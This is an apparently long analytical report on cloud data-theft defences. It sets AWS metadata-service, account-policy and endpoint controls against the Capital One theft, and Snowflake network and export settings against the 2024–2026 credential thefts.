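The rules so far limit what a thief can do with stolen credentials. In November 2019 AWS released a second version of the metadata service, IMDSv2, to make credentials harder to steal. In the first version, a program gets the credentials by sending the internal address a single GET request, the kind a browser sends to fetch a page. Almost any program that fetches web pages for outsiders can relay that request.

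IMDSv2 adds a step in which a program gets a secret token before requesting credentials. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that the program must send a PUT request, a type normally used to upload data, to get the token, and then include the token in each request for credentials. A token lasts at most six hours and works only from the server where the program obtained it.

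Each part of the design is aimed at a different weakness:

- AWS examined web application firewalls from other companies and found that the vast majority of misconfigured ones do not pass on PUT requests.
- Some proxies do pass them on, but normally add a line called X-Forwarded-For that gives the original caller's address. IMDSv2 gives no token to a request that contains this line.
- For servers misconfigured as routers, AWS limits how far the reply can travel. Each data packet has a counter that every machine forwarding it reduces by one, and a machine discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. By default, IMDSv2 sends the token with the counter at one, so the reply never gets beyond the server.

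PortSwigger's *‘Belt and suspenders’ protections added to metadata services* linked the first of these to the firewall mistake at Capital One. Whether IMDSv2 would have stopped Thompson depends on which requests the bank's server would relay. If it relayed only GET requests, she could not have obtained a token, and the theft would have ended at request 1.

If the server was an open SOCKS proxy, as the anonymous note to AWS described it, IMDSv2 would probably not have protected the credentials. Such a proxy opens a connection from the server and passes on whatever the caller sends, including a PUT request, without adding an X-Forwarded-For line. The packet counter wouldn't help, because the token only has to reach the proxy program on the same machine, which then sends it to the caller over a separate connection.

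IMDSv2 would also have failed if Thompson could run commands on the server, since a command can carry out both steps locally. Martini's description of the misconfiguration allows for this. In a simulation published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an analyst assumed that Thompson had command-line access to the server but acknowledged that the details were unknown.

The same uncertainty affects the bucket rule, because a bulk copy under reading B also needs a server that relays almost anything. A server that open would have let a thief defeat both controls. If the server relayed only simple web requests, either control would have been enough to stop the theft. The bucket rule would have helped Capital One most if Thompson got the credentials through an open proxy but then used them from her own connection, because IMDSv2 would not have prevented the theft of the credentials but the bucket rule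 would have blocked their use.

### Protecting the service before and after November 2019

IMDSv2 didn't exist in March 2019, but there were other ways to protect the metadata service. One was *AWS Metadata Proxy* (2018), which Netflix Skunkworks made public in September 2018. As CyberMaxx explains, it redirects every request for the metadata service to a small program that checks the user agent. An outsider exploiting an SSRF usually can't control the user agent, but that may not have been true at Capital One. AWS notes in its launch post for IMDSv2 that web application firewalls usually pass on a visitor's request with all its headers (information sent with the request) unchanged. Thompson could then have entered the user agent of an Amazon tool to pass the check.

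A local firewall rule on the server would have been stronger. AWS's launch post lists such rules among the existing ways to limit access to the metadata service. If Capital One had blocked the web application firewall's program from the service's internal address, an attacker could not have used an open proxy in that program to reach the service. This works only if the program doesn't need the role's credentials itself, and a thief who gains full control of the server can remove the rule.

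The most common mistake with IMDSv2 is to leave the first version switched on, which lets a thief ignore the new procedure. AWS enabled both versions by default at launch and left customers to turn the old one off. It counted each server's requests to the old version so that administrators could wait until the count reached zero before disabling it. Datadog Security Labs still found that teams were slow to change. InfoQ (2023) reported in November that new types of EC2 server would support only IMDSv2 unless the customer enabled the old version.

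Companies can also reject credentials obtained through the old version. AWS records the version that delivered each server's credentials in the key ec2:RoleDelivery, and a policy can deny every request where the value is below 2.0. This rule doesn't depend on the network, so if the thief had used the old version for request 1, it would block request 3 under both reading A and reading B. It would not stop a thief who can complete the two-step procedure.

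### Who was responsible for the missing protection

In October 2019, a few weeks before AWS released IMDSv2, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Amazon. *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, published by Wyden's office, quotes their conclusion that Amazon "shares some responsibility" for the theft. They argued that Amazon knew or should have known that outsiders could use SSRF against its customers' servers, and that it might have broken the law against unfair business practices by continuing to sell an unprotected service. They attached an e-mail as evidence that Amazon already knew of the problem.

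According to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services In Capital One*, the senators wrote that a researcher had publicly demonstrated the weakness in 2014, and that Amazon had certainly known of it since mid-2018. They also wrote that Google had required protection against SSRF since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017.

AWS called the letter "baseless". Its chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, had already written to Wyden on August 13 that SSRF "was not the primary factor". He blamed the misconfigured firewall, which Capital One had installed itself, and permissions that were probably broader than the bank intended. AWS believed Thompson had used SSRF, but that it was only one of several methods available to someone who had already got through the firewall.

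Schmidt was right about the permissions, since Thompson could copy only what the WAF-Role could read. His claim that she could have used another method is harder to assess. It holds if she could run commands on the server. But if the server only relayed simple web requests, the metadata service was the obvious route to the bank's files, and requiring a second step in that service would have stopped her.

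Schmidt also wrote that AWS knew of no other "noteworthy" SSRF compromises of its customers, but Thompson alone had taken credentials from at least 200 organizations. The number of customers with the same kind of mistake is a reason for AWS to provide a safer default, because it could change the metadata service for everyone, while each customer could fix only its own firewall.

However, the senators' comparison with Google and Microsoft is weaker than it looks. Both companies' metadata services require a fixed extra header in each request, which stops an attacker who controls only the address a server fetches. AWS argued in its launch post that many SSRF flaws also let the attacker add headers. If Capital One's firewall passed on a visitor's headers unchanged, Thompson could have supplied the required header.

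## Applying the rules to every account and to data leaving the network

The bucket rule protects one bucket, and Capital One had more than 700. Suppose a bank's staff get the rule right on any given bucket 99% of the time. On average, seven of 700 buckets would still be open, and the chance that none are would be less than one in 1,000:

0.99^700 ≈ 0.0009

A thief with a list of bucket names, like the one from request 2, can try every bucket and needs to find only one that is open and that the stolen role can read.

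Coverage also tends to get worse over time, because people, vendors' tools and automated programs keep creating buckets without the rule. In *A deep dive into AWS data perimeter misconfigurations*, a post for the monitoring company Datadog, Mooney tested this with Stratus Red Team, a free tool that runs known attacks against the user's own AWS accounts. One attack creates a bucket and deletes its files one by one, as ransomware might. It worked from any network because the new bucket had no network rule.

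In another of Mooney's tests, a compromised role replaced a bucket's policy with one that let an outside account read the files. This erased the original network rule, and Mooney then used the outside account to download a test file. Anyone who can edit a bucket's policy can therefore remove its network rule. Some companies run a program that repairs bad policies automatically, but the bucket stays open until the program runs.

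### Service control policies

A large company usually divides its work among many AWS accounts, grouped into organizational units under a single root. AWS's *How to use service control policies to set permission guardrails across accounts* explains that an administrator can attach a service control policy (SCP) to the root, a unit or a single account, and that it applies to everything below that point. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, an SCP limits every user and role in those accounts, even the root user, the login with full control of an account. It doesn't limit service-linked roles, which AWS's own services use, or anyone in the management account, from which the company runs the organization.

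Amazon publishes a sample SCP that denies requests signed with credentials AWS issued to a server, unless the requests come from a listed address range, a listed VPC or an AWS service acting for the caller. The sample would have covered Capital One's WAF-Role credentials, because they came from a server.

Under reading A, AWS would have refused requests 2 and 3. The SCP depends on who is calling, so it applies even to a listing request, which names no bucket. Under reading B, both requests would have passed if the bank had listed the firewall server's VPC or public address, and it would probably have had to list one of them for the server to work.

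Capital One could not have used this SCP at the time of the theft. Thompson did her main copying on March 22 and 23, and AWS (2019) announced on March 25 that customers could specify conditions in SCPs "starting today". Its walkthrough marks the condition element as new and available only in deny statements. The launch examples restricted AWS regions and protected an administrators' role, and didn't mention networks. But one of them used a global condition key to test the caller, and the source address and source VPC keys are also global.

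Before March 25, an SCP could deny an action to a whole account but could not exempt requests from the right network. Even a deny without exemptions might have stopped request 2. AWS's *SCP syntax* uses s3:ListAllMyBuckets, the permission Thompson's listing command needed, as its example of an action that an SCP can name. Denying that action would have blocked the command under both readings, because the deny would not have depended on the network. It would also have stopped the account's own staff from listing buckets, for instance in AWS's web console.

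The last listing by Thompson that Martini records was on April 21, 27 days after the announcement. Under reading A, AWS would have refused that request if the bank had adopted the new conditions at once, but Thompson already had the data by then. SCPs now also support conditions in allow statements (AWS, 2025), but this adds little for network rules, which work as denies.

An SCP doesn't restrict accounts outside the organization that sets it. packetmischief.ca's *five functional facts about aws service control policies* (2019) describes a company that uses an SCP to require encryption for every file saved to S3, but lets another company's account upload to one of its buckets. The other company can still upload unencrypted files.

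### Resource control policies

RCPs, which AWS added more than five years after the theft, also apply to outsiders. *How to use AWS Resource Control Policies*, by the cloud security company Wiz, gives an example. A company uses an SCP to stop its own users and roles from deleting the files in an important bucket. An intruder with administrator rights edits the bucket's policy to give an outside account full access, then uses that account to delete the files. The SCP doesn't apply to the outside account, but an RCP would.

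Wiz notes that an RCP covers more than separate bucket policies because it applies to every bucket in the accounts below it, including any created later. A person who can edit a bucket's policy can't remove the RCP. At launch, RCPs covered five services, including S3 and the services that hold encryption keys and issue temporary credentials. A later sample from Mooney also covers AWS's store for container images.

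A network RCP looks much like the bucket rule. In the version that AWS published with its 2025 condition keys, the deny covers every S3 action on every bucket, and takes effect only if all five tests are true:

deny = (address is outside the office range) AND (VPC endpoint is not the organization's) AND (caller has no exception tag) AND (caller is not an AWS service) AND (no AWS service is acting for the caller)

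Under reading A, request 3 would have failed for any bucket Thompson tried. It is less certain that request 2 would have failed, because it doesn't specify a bucket for the RCP to protect, so a bank would do better to block it with an SCP. Under reading B, request 3 would have passed if it went through one of the bank's VPC endpoints.

The second test uses aws:VpceOrgID, a key AWS released in August 2025 that identifies the organization that owns the endpoint. It replaces the long lists of VPCs that many companies had written programs to keep up to date. Those lists were hard to audit and took up space in SCPs and RCPs, whose length AWS limits. With the new key, an endpoint counts as trusted as soon as any of the company's accounts creates it. AWS advises companies to keep the old update program running until they have changed the policies everywhere.

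For services that don't yet support the key, a company has to keep listing its VPCs, or AWS will refuse legitimate requests.

The simpler test also accepts requests from more networks. A rule that names one VPC can separate the firewall server from the card applications even under reading B, but a rule that accepts all of the organization's endpoints can't. A related key, aws:VpceOrgPaths, accepts only endpoints in a particular organizational unit. If the bank had put its internet-facing servers in one unit and the card applications in another, an RCP with this key could have blocked a request relayed through the firewall server's endpoint. The bank could also have kept narrow rules on its most sensitive buckets, since a broad RCP doesn't cancel them.

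A company adds an RCP that checks who the caller is to stop outside accounts. Mooney's version denies every S3 request from a caller outside the organization unless the caller is an AWS service. With this rule in place, the compromised role in Mooney's test could still have rewritten the bucket's policy, but S3 would have refused the outside account's attempt to read the file. The rule would not have stopped Thompson, because the WAF-Role she used belonged to the bank.

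The exemption for AWS services needs its own safeguard because an outsider can set up an AWS service in their own account and direct it at the company's bucket. This is known as the confused deputy problem. Mooney's RCP therefore has a second statement that denies requests from AWS services unless they are made on behalf of an account in the organization.

### Endpoint policies and uploads to an outsider's bucket

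Under reading A, neither the listing nor the copying passed through one of the bank's endpoints, so no endpoint policy could have stopped them.

Under reading B, the relayed requests may have passed through an endpoint, but the usual organization-wide policy would have allowed the copying. AWS's sample comes down to one line:

allow if aws:PrincipalOrgID = the organization AND aws:ResourceOrgID = the organization

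The first key identifies the caller's organization, and the second identifies the organization that owns the bucket. The WAF-Role and the buckets both belonged to Capital One, so request 3 meets both conditions. To block it, Capital One would have needed a policy on the firewall server's endpoint that allowed only the few buckets the server used.

Endpoint policies are more useful against an intruder who already controls a server inside the network. Network rules on the buckets don't stop this intruder from reading files, because the requests come from inside the allowed network. The intruder still has to get the files out, and could do so by uploading them to a bucket in their own AWS account. A firewall that filters by address can't easily prevent this, since S3 uses the same addresses for all customers' buckets.

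An SCP can also use aws:ResourceOrgID, a key that did not exist in 2019:

deny if aws:ResourceOrgID ≠ the organization

AWS explains that users and roles under this rule can act only on the organization's own buckets, even if an outside bucket's policy grants them access. Whether the SCP or the endpoint policy blocks the upload depends on whose credentials the intruder uses and which route the request takes.

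| Credentials | Route to S3 | SCP | Endpoint policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server's role | VPC endpoint | Refuses | Refuses |
| The server's role | Public internet | Refuses | Doesn't apply |
| The intruder's own | VPC endpoint | Doesn't apply | Refuses |
| The intruder's own | Public internet | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

The path in the last row remains open because the credentials and the bucket both belong to the intruder, and the request bypasses the endpoint. The company has to block this path with ordinary network controls, either by giving the server no route to the internet or by sending its traffic through a proxy that allows only approved destinations. Without such controls, the intruder could skip S3 and upload the files to any website.

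According to Mooney, most of the endpoint policies that formed part of a data perimeter in Datadog's 2025 data checked only which account the caller belonged to, not where the data was going. An intruder using the server's own role passes that check and can send data to any bucket that will accept it. Mooney also warns against adding the "IfExists" suffix to the destination test. A personal AWS account that belongs to no organization has no aws:ResourceOrgID value, so with the suffix the endpoint would allow uploads to that account's buckets, which the rule is meant to block.

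Some of the company's own code runs outside its VPCs. AWS's Lambda service, which runs short programs without a dedicated server, puts them in an AWS-owned VPC by default. AWS points out that the company's endpoint policies don't apply there, so a program may be able to reach untrusted buckets. AWS's remedy is an SCP that stops anyone from creating or changing a Lambda program unless it is connected to one of the company's VPCs. SageMaker, AWS's machine learning service, also gives its notebooks and training jobs internet access by default, and a similar rule can require them to run in the company's VPC.

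### Copies that never cross the company's network

An intruder with enough permissions can copy data to an outside AWS account without downloading it. For example, the intruder can share a snapshot, which is a saved copy of a server's disk, with the outside account and then use that account to make a separate copy. The copying happens inside AWS, so the data doesn't pass through the company's firewall or endpoints.

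Mooney simulated the first part of such a theft by creating a disk, taking a snapshot and sharing it with an outside account. The sharing request went to AWS's public address, so the endpoint policy didn't apply. An SCP based on aws:ResourceOrgID doesn't block the request either, because the snapshot belongs to the company and the outside account appears only as a setting in the request.

Companies therefore have to deny the sharing actions themselves. Amazon's samples include SCPs that do this for many services. The table lists some of the main routes, along with two that start from a bucket.

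| Route | What the intruder does | Policy that blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Disk snapshot | Shares it with an outside account or makes it public | SCP denying ec2:ModifySnapshotAttribute |
| Machine image (a template for starting servers, including the contents of their disks) | Shares it or makes it public | SCP denying ec2:ModifyImageAttribute |
| Database snapshot | Shares it or makes it public | SCP denying rds:ModifyDBSnapshotAttribute and the equivalent for database clusters |
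| Redshift, AWS's data warehouse | Authorizes an outside account to use a data share or snapshot | SCP denying the two authorizing actions |
| AWS Resource Access Manager, a general sharing tool | Creates a share open to outsiders, which the tool permits by default | SCP denying shares that allow outsiders |
| Bucket policy | Adds an outside account, which then reads the files | RCP denying callers from outside the organization |
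| S3 replication | Tells S3 to copy files automatically to an outsider's bucket | SCP denying actions on outside buckets, and another limiting who can set up replication |

S3 replicates files using a role in the customer's account, so an SCP that denies every action on outside buckets should stop replication to them. Mooney's shorter sample would not, because it covers only four actions (reading, saving, deleting and listing files) and replication uses others.

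All of these methods require permissions beyond reading files. Nothing in Martini's complaint suggests that the WAF-Role could share snapshots or edit bucket policies, and Thompson didn't need to do either. A bank that had blocked direct downloads from outside would still have had to block these methods for roles with those permissions.

### Introducing the rules without breaking anything

A mistake in an SCP or RCP at the root can disrupt the whole company, rather than the single bucket that a faulty bucket policy would disrupt. According to Wiz, neither SCPs nor RCPs have a trial mode that only logs what they would block. The company therefore has to work out in advance which legitimate requests a rule would block.

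Wiz suggests starting with IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS tool that finds resources shared with outsiders. It shows which outsiders have access but not how they use it. CloudTrail can show some of that use, although by default it doesn't record reads of individual files. For a network rule, the company can check several weeks of logged requests against the rule and investigate each one it would block. Someone should identify the owner of every unfamiliar address before permitting it. Under reading A, if Capital One had done this with its logs from late March 2019, it would have found Thompson's requests among those from unknown networks. An administrator hurrying to avoid an outage might still have approved the address.

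The next step is to apply the rule to a small part of the company. AWS's *Service control policy examples* advises testing in a separate organization or a unit that resembles the real one, then moving slowly to broader units. Wiz recommends going from a test account to development, then staging, then production accounts in groups. Amazon's general network samples apply only to users and roles tagged dp:include:network, so the company can also limit the first stage by tagging a few roles at a time.

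A rule that depends on this tag doesn't restrict stolen credentials from an untagged role. If Capital One had used the general sample but not yet tagged the WAF-Role, the rule wouldn't have blocked any of Thompson's requests. Amazon's separate sample for servers' roles doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't use the tag.

An SCP that confines staff to the company's own buckets will block some AWS features unless it includes exceptions. SageMaker, for example, reads pre-trained models from a bucket that AWS owns. Service Catalog, which lets staff set up approved products, saves templates to another AWS-owned bucket using the employee's credentials. Amazon's sample policy allows this only when the request comes through an AWS service, so the employee can't use the exception to upload files directly.

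Business partners need exceptions too, but an exception based only on a bucket's name is unsafe. If the partner deletes its bucket, a stranger can create one with the same name and receive the company's files. AWS's sample SCP therefore also checks that the named bucket still belongs to the partner's account.

Companies can also exempt a user or role by giving it an exception tag. Anyone who can set the tag can therefore exempt a role they control. Amazon's samples include policies that restrict who can change these tags.

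Administrators can lock themselves out as well. AWS's SCP walkthrough includes a policy that prevents changes to a central security team's role. The first version also blocks the team itself, so the second adds an exception for that role. Detaching the default policy that allows everything is a more serious mistake. SCPs must allow a request at every level of the organization, so if an administrator removes that policy from a unit without replacing it, everyone in the unit's accounts loses access.

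Because SCPs don't apply to the management account, an administrator there can still detach a faulty SCP. The same exemption makes a break-in there more dangerous, so companies should run as little as possible in that account. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 14% of organizations ran servers in their management account, up from 9% a year earlier. If one of those servers had the same firewall mistake as Capital One's, no SCP would limit what a thief could do with the server's credentials.

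RCPs can still cause problems after the rollout. In Wiz's tests, a request blocked by an RCP returned only a general "AccessDenied" message that didn't mention the RCP, so an engineer who didn't know about the policy could spend a long time looking for the cause. Wiz also warns that an RCP stops applying to an account that moves to another unit or organization. If the RCP was the only thing keeping a badly configured bucket private, the move exposes the bucket. AWS is testing a setup in which it manages these policies itself for a limited number of customers. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* includes one that stops project members from taking an account out of the organization.

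### How many companies use these policies

Datadog examined thousands of organizations in September 2026 and found that 55% used a data perimeter in AWS. Most of them had built it from policies on individual buckets.

| Method | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | 40% | 55% |
| Bucket policies | 33% | 47% |
| VPC endpoint policies | 13% | 19% |
| SCPs | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| RCPs | 0.1% | 0.4% |

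Almost all organizations could have used SCPs or RCPs, since 96% had already grouped their accounts with AWS Organizations, which provides both. Finding and maintaining exceptions is a more likely obstacle, although Datadog didn't ask about reasons.

Datadog sells cloud monitoring and security software, so it has a commercial interest in showing gaps. The organizations in the sample are its own customers and may be more careful than most. Datadog also counted any policy as a data perimeter if at least one statement contained one of a list of condition keys, whether or not the policy would stop a thief. Mooney describes a bucket policy that lets CloudTrail save logs only on behalf of the company's own account. That policy would count because it contains one of the keys, but it would not have refused any of Thompson's requests. The share of these organizations with a rule that could have stopped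 request 3 is therefore probably well below 55%.

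## Restricting Snowflake logins and exports

Snowflake stores its customers' tables in its own cloud accounts, so none of the AWS rules described so far would have applied to the thieves' requests, even if a victim had set them all on its own accounts. Only Snowflake's own settings could have blocked those requests. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Breach Debrief*, Snowflake secures the application, while each customer is responsible for configuring it and controlling its own users' access.

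### How a network policy works

According to Snowflake, an administrator restricts logins in three steps:

1. Create one or more network rules. A rule is a list of network locations of a single type, such as ordinary internet addresses (IPv4) or the identifiers of VPC endpoints. It doesn't specify whether those locations are good or bad.
2. Create a network policy, which puts the rules on an allowed list, a blocked list or both.
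3. Activate the policy for the whole account, for one user, or for a security integration, the Snowflake object that handles logins through another system.

Once the allowed list contains any IPv4 address, Snowflake refuses every IPv4 address that isn't on the list. The blocked list is mostly useful for exceptions, such as one bad address inside an allowed range.

An integration's policy overrides a user's, which overrides the account's. Some programs log in through OAuth, a standard in which a program presents an access token instead of a password. When a program requests a token from Snowflake's own OAuth system, Snowflake normally ignores the user's policy and checks only the integration's and the account's. A company that restricted each user but set no policy for the integration or the account would therefore allow those requests from any network.

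Some companies connect to Snowflake through a VPC endpoint or its Microsoft Azure equivalent. Putting only the endpoint's identifier on the allowed list doesn't shut out the public internet, because a rule about private endpoints has no effect on public requests. The administrator must also block all IPv4 addresses (0.0.0.0/0). The private connection will still work, because Snowflake ignores IPv4 rules for requests that arrive privately if the allowed list contains a rule for private endpoints.

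### Downloads from a stage need a separate setting

An internal stage (a stage inside Snowflake) holds its files in cloud storage, so a user's program contacts two systems to download a file. It sends the GET command to the Snowflake service and then fetches the file from the cloud storage.

By default, a network policy protects only the Snowflake service, not internal stages. An account administrator can change this by turning on ENFORCE_NETWORK_RULES_FOR_INTERNAL_STAGES, a setting listed in Snowflake's *Parameters*. Snowflake's *Network rules* explains that an IPv4 rule for incoming requests then covers both the service and an internal stage on AWS. A rule that names a VPC endpoint still covers only the service, so the administrator needs a second rule, in INTERNAL_STAGE mode, for downloads from the stage. Snowflake's *AWS VPC interface endpoints for internal stages* describes how to keep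 these transfers on Amazon's internal network.

The setting has several limits:

- It doesn't work on Azure, where a customer can only block all public access to the stage.
- It ignores address lists in the older format, which Snowflake used before it introduced network rules. A customer who switches it on without converting the old list can find that legitimate downloads fail with error 403.
- A policy attached to a security integration never restricts a stage.
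- On Snowflake's two cheaper editions, a rule that protects a stage can hold only 10 address ranges. On the Business Critical edition and above, a policy can hold about 250.

### Requests 4 and 6 against an allowlist

Suppose a victim's staff all reach the internet through the addresses 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255, and its Snowflake account runs on AWS. Four commands are enough:

```
CREATE NETWORK RULE company_networks
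  TYPE = IPV4
  MODE = INGRESS
  VALUE_LIST = ('203.0.113.0/24');

CREATE NETWORK POLICY company_only
  ALLOWED_NETWORK_RULE_LIST = ('company_networks');

ALTER ACCOUNT SET NETWORK_POLICY = company_only;

ALTER ACCOUNT SET ENFORCE_NETWORK_RULES_FOR_INTERNAL_STAGES = true;
```

Request 4 came from addresses outside the range, so Snowflake would have refused the login even though the password was correct. Without a session, the thieves could not have sent requests 5 and 6.

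The last command matters only if a thief gets past the login check. The table compares the method the group used with two others it could have tried from an infected machine on an allowed network.

| Thief's method | Request 4 | Request 6, stage setting off | Request 6, stage setting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs in from a VPN or rented server | Refused | Never sent | Never sent |
| Relays the commands through the infected machine, but downloads the files straight to an outside server | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
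| Relays both the commands and the files through the infected machine | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The stage setting therefore forces the thief to pull all the data through the victim's network, where the transfer is slower and the victim is more likely to notice it.

An allowlist can also interrupt a theft that has already begun. When an administrator activates a policy, Snowflake blocks further queries by anyone already logged in from a forbidden location. A victim that noticed request 5 in time could probably have prevented request 6 this way.

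Administrators are less likely to lock themselves out with a Snowflake network policy than with an AWS policy, because Snowflake returns an error if they try to activate an account policy that would block the address they are connecting from. Snowflake also recommends testing new rules on individual users before applying them to everyone.

### Where an allowlist is weak

Employees who work from home or travel don't have fixed IP addresses. Companies usually have them connect through the company's own VPN, so that all their logins reach Snowflake from one known address. A thief then has to get past the VPN's login, which needs its own second factor. Allowing a commercial VPN's addresses instead would be a bad mistake, because a thief can subscribe to the same service.

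Administrators under pressure may give a travelling employee a personal policy that permits every address. A thief with that employee's password can then log in from anywhere. To know how well its allowlist protects it, a company has to check the policies on individual users as well as the one on the account.

The same problem is harder to solve for contractors, because the customer doesn't control their machines or networks. The customer can require contractors to use its VPN, or allow logins from the contractor's office network for those users only. Adding the office network to the account-wide allowlist is riskier, because anyone on that network could then try any employee's password.

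Outside services are another large gap. Companies let analytics and marketing tools read their Snowflake tables, and the tools' vendors store the tokens or passwords for this access. A customer that uses an allowlist has to include the vendor's IP addresses for the tool to work. The allowlist blocks a thief who uses the stolen credentials from elsewhere, but not one who uses them from inside the vendor's systems.

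### Thefts through outside services in 2025 and 2026

Criminals turned to such services soon after the Snowflake thefts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) described a campaign against users of Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records. The thieves used tokens from Drift, a sales chat tool that customers had connected to their Salesforce accounts. Within two days, the investigators found that the theft extended to other connections and told Drift's customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised.

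In April 2026, thieves used the same method against Snowflake's customers. RH-ISAC's *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers*, from an information-sharing group for retailers and hotels, reports that they took authentication tokens from a software vendor and used them mainly against Snowflake accounts. The extortion group ShinyHunters claimed responsibility, said it had stolen data from dozens of companies, and named the vendor as Anodot, whose product detects anomalies in business data. According to ThaiCERT's *Vimeo Confirms Data Breach Affecting 119,000 Users* (2026), the video company Vimeo was one victim, and the thieves released more than 106 gigabytes of its data after ransom talks reportedly failed.

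RH-ISAC does not report where the thieves used the tokens, so it is unclear whether an allowlist would have stopped them. If they used their own servers, a Snowflake policy that limited Anodot's login to Anodot's IP addresses would have blocked them. But ShinyHunters claimed to have had access to Anodot's systems for some time, and the policy would have allowed any queries the group sent from there.

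A theft from AWS customers in October 2026 provides better evidence about addresses. In *Trusted by Default*, Morrow, Johnstone and Read (2026) investigated the misuse of credentials belonging to Qubole, a data-processing service. Each Qubole customer had created a role in its own AWS account that Qubole's account could take on, normally by supplying an External ID, a string agreed with the customer. The thief had the External IDs too, and every attempt that the investigators attributed to the thief succeeded. The thief then listed the buckets each role could reach and downloaded files, sometimes entire buckets in a single session.

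The requests to assume the roles came from addresses of Mullvad, a commercial VPN, and most of the activity came from a server rented from OVH, a hosting company. Qubole's legitimate traffic came from AWS. A customer that allowed its Qubole role to be assumed only from Qubole's usual addresses would have blocked the thief's requests. The thief might then have tried to send them through Qubole's own servers, but nothing suggests the thief needed to do so in October.

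Many of these customers could have protected themselves even more simply, by deleting the role, without learning any addresses. In most of the environments that Morrow and colleagues examined, only the thief used Qubole's access that month.

A theft from the fashion retailer ASOS, also in October 2026, shows a different limit. Poireault (2026) reports in *ASOS Confirms Data Breach Linked to Stolen Employee Credentials* that the attacker impersonated a trusted contact to get an employee's login, then used it to reach outside platforms that held customer information. The attacker sent ASOS's customers a notification claiming to have compromised a Snowflake database. Snowflake found no compromise of its platform, and the attacker later told the BBC that they got in through Simon AI, a marketing tool built on Snowflake's technology.

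If that account is right, a network policy on ASOS's own Snowflake account might not have helped. The attacker would have logged in to the marketing tool, and any request from the tool to Snowflake would have come from the tool's usual addresses. ASOS would have needed to limit which addresses could log in to the tool itself.

### Export settings and request 5

An allowlist controls who can connect. Other Snowflake settings, all off by default, limit what a logged-in user can do with query results.

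The COPY INTO command, which the thieves used to fill a stage inside Snowflake, can also write to a bucket outside it. Snowflake's *COPY INTO &lt;location&gt;* shows that the user can put an outside bucket's keys directly in the command. A thief could supply the address and keys of a bucket in their own AWS account, and Snowflake would deliver the files there. This combines requests 5 and 6 in one command. A network policy would not check this outgoing traffic, because it covers only incoming requests.

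| Setting | What Snowflake refuses when it is on | Effect on request 5 |
|---|---|---|
| PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INLINE_URL | Exports to an outside address typed into the command | None |
| REQUIRE_STORAGE_INTEGRATION_FOR_STAGE_CREATION | Creating a stage for outside private storage without a storage integration, an object that holds the access arrangements in place of keys | None |
| REQUIRE_STORAGE_INTEGRATION_FOR_STAGE_OPERATION | Using an outside stage that relies on keys | None |
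| PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INTERNAL_STAGES | Exports to any stage inside Snowflake | Refused, if the setting stays on |

The first three work best together. If a company blocks only addresses typed into the command, a thief whose stolen account can create stages can still export data by putting the same address and keys into a new stage. Snowflake recommends all three to administrators who want to restrict how data leaves. The three would not have affected request 5, because the group's temporary stage was inside Snowflake.

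The fourth setting would have refused request 5, but in 2024 a thief logged in as an employee could probably have turned it off with one command and repeated the export. Snowflake's *Changes to the PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INLINE_URL and PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INTERNAL_STAGES parameters* explains that before a change in early 2025, any user could alter this setting at the user level. Now only an account administrator can alter it.

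Blocking exports also interferes with normal work. Tenable's *4.8 Ensure that the PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INLINE_URL account parameter is set to true*, a check based on a published security benchmark, warns that this setting can break existing manual and automatic exports. Companies should find those exports and move them to approved stages before turning it on. Blocking internal stages could be more disruptive, because analysts use them for ordinary downloads, but it would be easier to apply to the many users who only read dashboards.

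Even with all four settings on, a thief can still read the data with a SELECT query and save the returned rows to a file. Candid.Technology's *UNC5537 targets Snowflake customer databases in extensive data theft* lists direct SELECT queries among the group's commands. This method is less convenient than downloading compressed files from a stage, but a simple script can copy a large table in pieces.

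Two other settings don't stop a determined thief, because users can change both for their own sessions. ROWS_PER_RESULTSET caps the number of rows in a result and has no limit by default. JDBC_ENABLE_PUT_GET controls whether the JDBC driver, one of Snowflake's connection programs, accepts the GET command. This setting has no effect on a thief who uses a different program.

The stolen account's permissions are the remaining limit on what a thief can read directly. If the account can query only one region's sales, the thief can read only those sales, whichever command they use. RH-ISAC likewise recommends giving each outside vendor access only to the data it strictly needs.

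### Allowlists compared with multi-factor authentication

Besides the missing second factor and the unchanged passwords, Mandiant found that the accounts had no allowlists, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* reports. Request 4 needed all three weaknesses:

login succeeds = (password still valid) AND (no second factor required) AND (address permitted)

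Either multi-factor authentication or an allowlist alone would therefore have stopped request 4. A new password would also have stopped it, until malware collected that one too. Customers often had a chance to change their passwords, since SecurityWeek reports that about 80% of the accounts had previously had credentials exposed.

The two controls fail in different circumstances, which is a good reason to use both.

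| How the thief gets in | Allowlist | Multi-factor authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a stolen password from a VPN, as in 2024 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Uses a stolen password from an allowed network | Accepts | Refuses |
| Tricks an employee into giving up both the password and the code, then logs in from elsewhere | Refuses | Accepts |
| Uses a vendor's stolen token from an outside server | Refuses, if the vendor's login works only from the vendor's addresses | Doesn't apply |
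| Uses a vendor's stolen token from inside the vendor's network | Accepts | Doesn't apply |
| Controls an employee's computer while a session is open | Accepts, if the computer is on an allowed network | Accepts |

If a company could introduce only multi-factor authentication or a list of allowed network addresses for its staff, multi-factor authentication would usually be the better choice, because it works wherever people are and there is no list to maintain. Administrators can weaken it for convenience, though, by turning on ALLOW_CLIENT_MFA_CACHING. This setting, off by default, lets Snowflake's programs save proof of the second factor on the user's computer so that they don't ask for it at every connection. Malware that collects saved passwords might be able to collect that proof too.

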